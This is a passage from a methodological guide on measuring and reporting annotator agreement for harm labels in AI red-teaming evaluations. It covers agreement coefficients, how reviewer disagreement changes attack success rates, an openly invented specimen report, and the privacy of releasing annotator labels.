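| Sampling | Where the items came from and how likely each kind was to enter the sample |
| Independence | What annotators could see, and whether they had discussed the items |
| Missing labels | How many, why, and what the calculation did with them |
| Primary coefficient | Its name, distance and chance baseline, and when the project chose them |
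| Results by category | Prevalence, agreement, and the number of items that one or both annotators marked |
| Intervals | The method, and whether it covers variation in items, annotators or both |
| Other choices | The result under at least one other distance or baseline |
| Causes of disagreement | The share due to mistakes, ambiguous items and differing standards, and how the project found out |

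The definition of an item can change both the level of agreement and what the data mean. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about a team that labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes in longer passages instead of single sentences, because it expected agreement to rise. The team then counted a stereotype once even if a lawyer had repeated it three times, although repetition probably affects a jury. A red-teaming project that labels whole conversations similarly loses information about how often a threat was repeated.

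Software may also be designed for a label format that the project didn't use. In *Inter-coder Agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff describes coefficients for a text-analysis program whose codes are mutually exclusive within each group. If someone applies two codes from one group to the same text, he considers it a confusion to correct and the resulting coefficient unfit to publish. A project using such a program for overlapping harms would need to put hate and harassment in separate groups.

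Krippendorff also lists practices that make agreement "deceptively higher", including choosing annotators who know each other well or have a stake in the result, training them thoroughly without documenting it, and letting them settle doubts by consensus. Small safety teams can't always avoid these practices, since the annotators are often the paper's authors, but readers need to know about them. James points out that paying a flat rate per item rewards speed and that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

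ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* suggests sampling enough items for each category to produce five agreements by chance. If two annotators each tick a category at rate p, they both tick it by chance on p² of the items, so the rule requires 5 / p² items. That is 500 items at a rate of 10%, 2,000 at 5% and 50,000 at 1%. A project needs far fewer than 50,000 items for a useful interval, so the rule is a poor guide for rare harms.

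The project should record its choice of primary coefficient in a dated document before labelling starts, because combining three chance baselines with four distances already gives twelve possible coefficients.

*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), a study of newspaper articles, shows how much a small table can reveal. Each pair of its three annotators shared 40 articles, and kappa before adjudication was as follows:

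| Pair | Raw agreement | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 75.0% | 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| 1 and 3 | 92.5% | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| All pairs | 87.5% | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.85 |

The overall kappa of 0.74 doesn't show that one pair had weak agreement, though that pair's 40 articles may just have been harder. The table also lets readers check the study's explanation that the 61% prevalence lowered kappa. PABAK, which removes the effect of prevalence, is 0.75, so prevalence made almost no difference.

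Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes of disagreement. Annotators may not follow the instructions, the instructions may not settle the case, the item may not contain enough information, or the answer may depend on personal values. The fifth cause is using the wrong annotators, for example when a model supplies labels meant to record human preferences. Reporting unclear instructions and missing information separately is useful because rewriting the policy won't help if the annotator needed to see the previous message. Harvey and colleagues also cite research in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, even though widespread disagreement more likely meant there was a problem with the task.

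### Where 0.67 and 0.80 come from

Many readers will first check whether alpha passes 0.67 or 0.80. Both cut-offs come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis (the systematic coding of texts), where he offered the lower one very tentatively. Jean Carletta introduced them to computational linguistics in 1996, and researchers in that field began to treat them as pass marks. Krippendorff later made 0.80 the minimum for serious work and called even that a fairly low standard, but he also wrote that there is no set answer to how much reliability is enough. In a 2002 textbook, Kimberly Neuendorf concluded that only 0.90 would satisfy everyone.

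For a rare category such as threats, alpha is almost the same as positive agreement. At an alpha of 0.80, a second annotator would reject about one in five threat labels, and at 0.67 about one in three. That much disagreement may be fine for tracking whether threats are rising, but not for deciding whom to report to the police.

The other common standard is the verbal scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* lists the bands as slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) is another study that applies this kappa scale to AC1.

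Two recent datasets show the problem. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, three annotators answered a yes/no question about each item. In one language they were unanimous on 84% of items, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero. For *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated the evidence and reasoning that models gave for German fact-checks, on a scale from 0 to 10. The same labels earn very different descriptions depending on the baseline:

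| Labels | Kappa or alpha | Description | AC1 or AC2 | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menzner and Leidner, news bias | 0.23 | fair | 0.90 | almost perfect |
| *Gold vs. Translation*, one language | 0.25 | fair | 0.88 | almost perfect |
| German fact-checks, average | 0.16 | slight | 0.76 | substantial |

AC2 is a version of AC1 for ratings on a scale. The German annotators' scores differed by 0.84 points on average. If most answers got similar scores, as the researchers suggest, that would be too much disagreement to tell better answers from worse ones reliably.

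Changing the distance has the same effect. The two annotators in the ten-item example had "moderate" agreement with exact match (0.47) and "almost perfect" agreement on whether an item was harmful at all (0.81). Writing, for example, that a second annotator confirmed 80 of every 100 threat labels is clearer than using these adjectives.

### Carrying disagreement into the headline result

Red-teaming reports usually lead with the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced a harmful response. Suppose two reviewers check 1,000 attacks on a model. The first marks 120 as successful, the second marks 150, and both mark 100 of the same attacks. Kappa is 0.70, which many researchers would call substantial. Yet the success rate is 10% if both reviewers must agree and 17% if either is enough.

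This can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model is also attacked 1,000 times. One reviewer marks 135 successes and the other marks 130, with 125 in common, so kappa is 0.93.

| What counts as a success | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers mark it | 10.0% | 12.5% | Model 1 |
| The first reviewer marks it | 12.0% | 13.5% | Model 1 |
| The second reviewer marks it | 15.0% | 13.0% | Model 2 |
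| Either reviewer marks it | 17.0% | 14.0% | Model 2 |

More attacks wouldn't solve this. With 10,000 per model and the same rates, the sampling error on each difference would be about one percentage point, so Model 1 would be clearly safer by the first rule and clearly less safe by the last. The second reviewer alone marked 50 of Model 1's responses but only 5 of Model 2's. This may be because Model 1 often refuses and then offers a milder version of what was asked, and the policy doesn't specify whether that counts. The team should settle that question, have someone review the disputed responses without knowing which model wrote them, and publish the range beside the final rate.

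The range from 10% to 17% doesn't account for sampling error or for successes that both reviewers missed, so it isn't a confidence interval. It also widens with each added reviewer, so a project with a large panel should publish each reviewer's rate as well.

Changing the automatic evaluator has reversed which of two models appears more vulnerable to attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, two of Meta's older open models. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation service put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator found little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%.

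The HarmBench classifier missed 14 Llama 3 responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The moderation service flagged 32 apparent refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. After correction for multiple tests, the difference between the models remained statistically significant only when measured with the moderation service. One person assigned all the human labels, so they aren't enough to determine which evaluator was right.

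The eight evaluators all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, or 89%. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes that the human annotator found. The success rate also depended on the scoring rule. With one judge model that rated harm from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when a 3 counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

Wan and colleagues recommend stating the criterion for harm and choosing an evaluator that fits it. They also recommend reporting the judge's instructions, version and cut-off, and checking comparisons with more than one evaluator. Papers often omit the criterion. Of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims that one system is safer than another rely on comparing success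 rates that measure different things.

The same approach works for a model's accuracy on a labelled benchmark. *Gold vs. Translation* reports accuracy on the 477 items with a majority label, and a lower bound that counts the 23 unresolved ties as errors. A model that is right on 90% of the 477 items would have a lower bound of 86%.

### A specimen report

The project below is invented, and so are all its figures.

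> The team drew 1,020 chatbot responses at random from 14,600 red-team attacks, using only one version of each request. Six trained annotators, none of whom had written attacks, followed version 2.1 of the labelling policy. Two of them, paired at random, labelled each response without seeing each other's labels or the red-teamer's claim. The form required a yes or no for each of five categories and allowed more than one yes. The agreement figures exclude 20 responses that received only one set of labels because an annotator left the project. Before labelling began, the team chose to measure agreement using alpha, with Hamming distance and a chance baseline from pooled rates. Overall alpha was 0.69 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.73). The intervals come from resampling responses and don't cover variation between annotators.

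| Category | Both yes | One yes | Prevalence | Positive agreement | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 90 | 60 | 12.0% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| Harassment | 110 | 100 | 16.0% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.69 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 20 | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 to 0.87 |
| Threats | 16 | 8 | 2.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| Fraud | 3 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.60 | too few items |
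| Any harm | 210 | 70 | 24.5% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 to 0.85 |

Attacks succeeded 21% of the time if both annotators had to find harm and 28% if one was enough. A third reviewer confirmed 33 of the 70 disputed successes, for a final rate of 24.3%. Annotators differed on at least one category for 170 responses, and the team reviewed 100 of these. Annotators withdrew a label on 31 of the reviewed responses. On another 38, both sets of labels were defensible, mostly because the policy doesn't specify whether hate aimed at a named person is also harassment. Twelve could not be judged without earlier messages, and 19 disagreements remained unresolved. The team also reviewed 100 responses with identical labels and found two mistakes. With the AC1 baseline, overall agreement would be 0.96, but it could not have been lower than 0.84 at these rates. The sample contains too little fraud to test the fraud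 labels.

The harassment result is below even the more lenient traditional threshold, but readers can see why and decide whether that matters for their use. Someone training a filter for all harmful responses can rely mostly on the last row of the table, but someone counting harassment should wait until the policy is revised to settle the overlap with hate and new labels are collected under the new wording.

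### A poor version of the same report

The invented team could have written this instead:

> Expert annotators labelled 1,000 responses with almost perfect agreement (96%, AC1 = 0.96), confirming the quality of the dataset. The attack success rate was 24.3%.

The numbers are all correct, but a reviewer should ask several questions:

| Question | Answer for this project |
|---|---|
| How much of the 96% comes from both annotators answering no? | 4,549 of the 5,000 pairs of answers, or 91% |
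| How low could AC1 have been? | 0.84 |
| Which coefficient did the team choose in advance? | Alpha, which was 0.69 |
| Which common category had the lowest agreement? | Harassment, with an alpha of 0.63 |
| How many examples of the rarest harm did both annotators find? | Three, all fraud |
| How many successes did only one annotator find? | 70, so the rate could be anywhere from 21% to 28% |
| What made the annotators experts? | They had training in the policy and had written none of the attacks |
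| Do the labels agree because they are right? | Agreement can't show this, though a review of 100 matching responses found only two mistakes |

A reviewer who can make only one request should ask, for each category, how many items both annotators marked, how many only one marked and how many neither marked. With two annotators, those three counts are enough to calculate alpha, AC1, PABAK and positive agreement for the category. A p-value can't replace them because, as James notes, it tests whether agreement is better than chance and doesn't show how precise the estimate is.

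### Which labels to release

Several researchers told Harvey and colleagues that some of their items were truly ambiguous but that they needed a single label for later work. A dataset can serve both purposes by keeping the original labels and the final one in separate columns. For the comment about Haddad, the record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Annotator 17 | hate, harassment |
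| Annotator 42 | hate |
| Ambiguity flag | yes: policy unclear |
| Reason code | both labels valid |
| Adjudicated label set | hate, harassment |
| Policy version | 2.1 |

The flag should mean that a reviewer found the item ambiguous, not merely that the annotators disagreed. In the specimen project, 31 of the 100 disagreements reviewed involved mistakes, and flagging those as ambiguous would protect bad labels from correction. The project should leave the flag blank for items that nobody has reviewed, because "no" would imply that someone had checked.

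*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urges projects to publish each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and let users decide whether to combine them. This is already practical, as *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) brings together eight public datasets that identify which anonymous annotator gave each label. Each annotator's ID has to stay the same throughout a dataset so that users can test whether the same people keep taking the same side. The ID should change between datasets so that outsiders can't profile someone's judgements over several years.

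*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual labels usually carries little risk if the IDs are random and the data has only loose links to institutions and times. That is reasonable for doctors labelling scans, but harm labels can reveal more about the annotator. Someone who never marks mockery of a particular religion as hateful, for example, may be showing a personal belief. A project that will publish individual labels should therefore tell annotators before they start.

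Publishing annotators' personal details requires more care than publishing their labels. The 2021 paper recommends releasing demographic information when a project can do so responsibly, because it helps users see whose views the labels represent. One dataset in the 2023 collection, HS-Brexit, records whether each annotator is a Muslim immigrant. This detail is relevant to labelling hate speech about immigration, but on a small team, colleagues might easily use it to work out who gave which labels. A project with a small team could publish the team's overall composition and leave personal details out of individual records.

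Written explanations are even riskier. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), a study of interviews that Anthropic published, warns that AI agents greatly reduce the time and expertise needed to identify people from such text, and that even general descriptions can be enough. An annotator who explains a label by mentioning a job, a town or a past experience of abuse could be easy to find. It is safer to publish reason codes and give full explanations only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

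If the responses are too dangerous to publish, the project can release the labels with random item numbers. Other researchers could then recalculate every agreement figure without seeing the responses.
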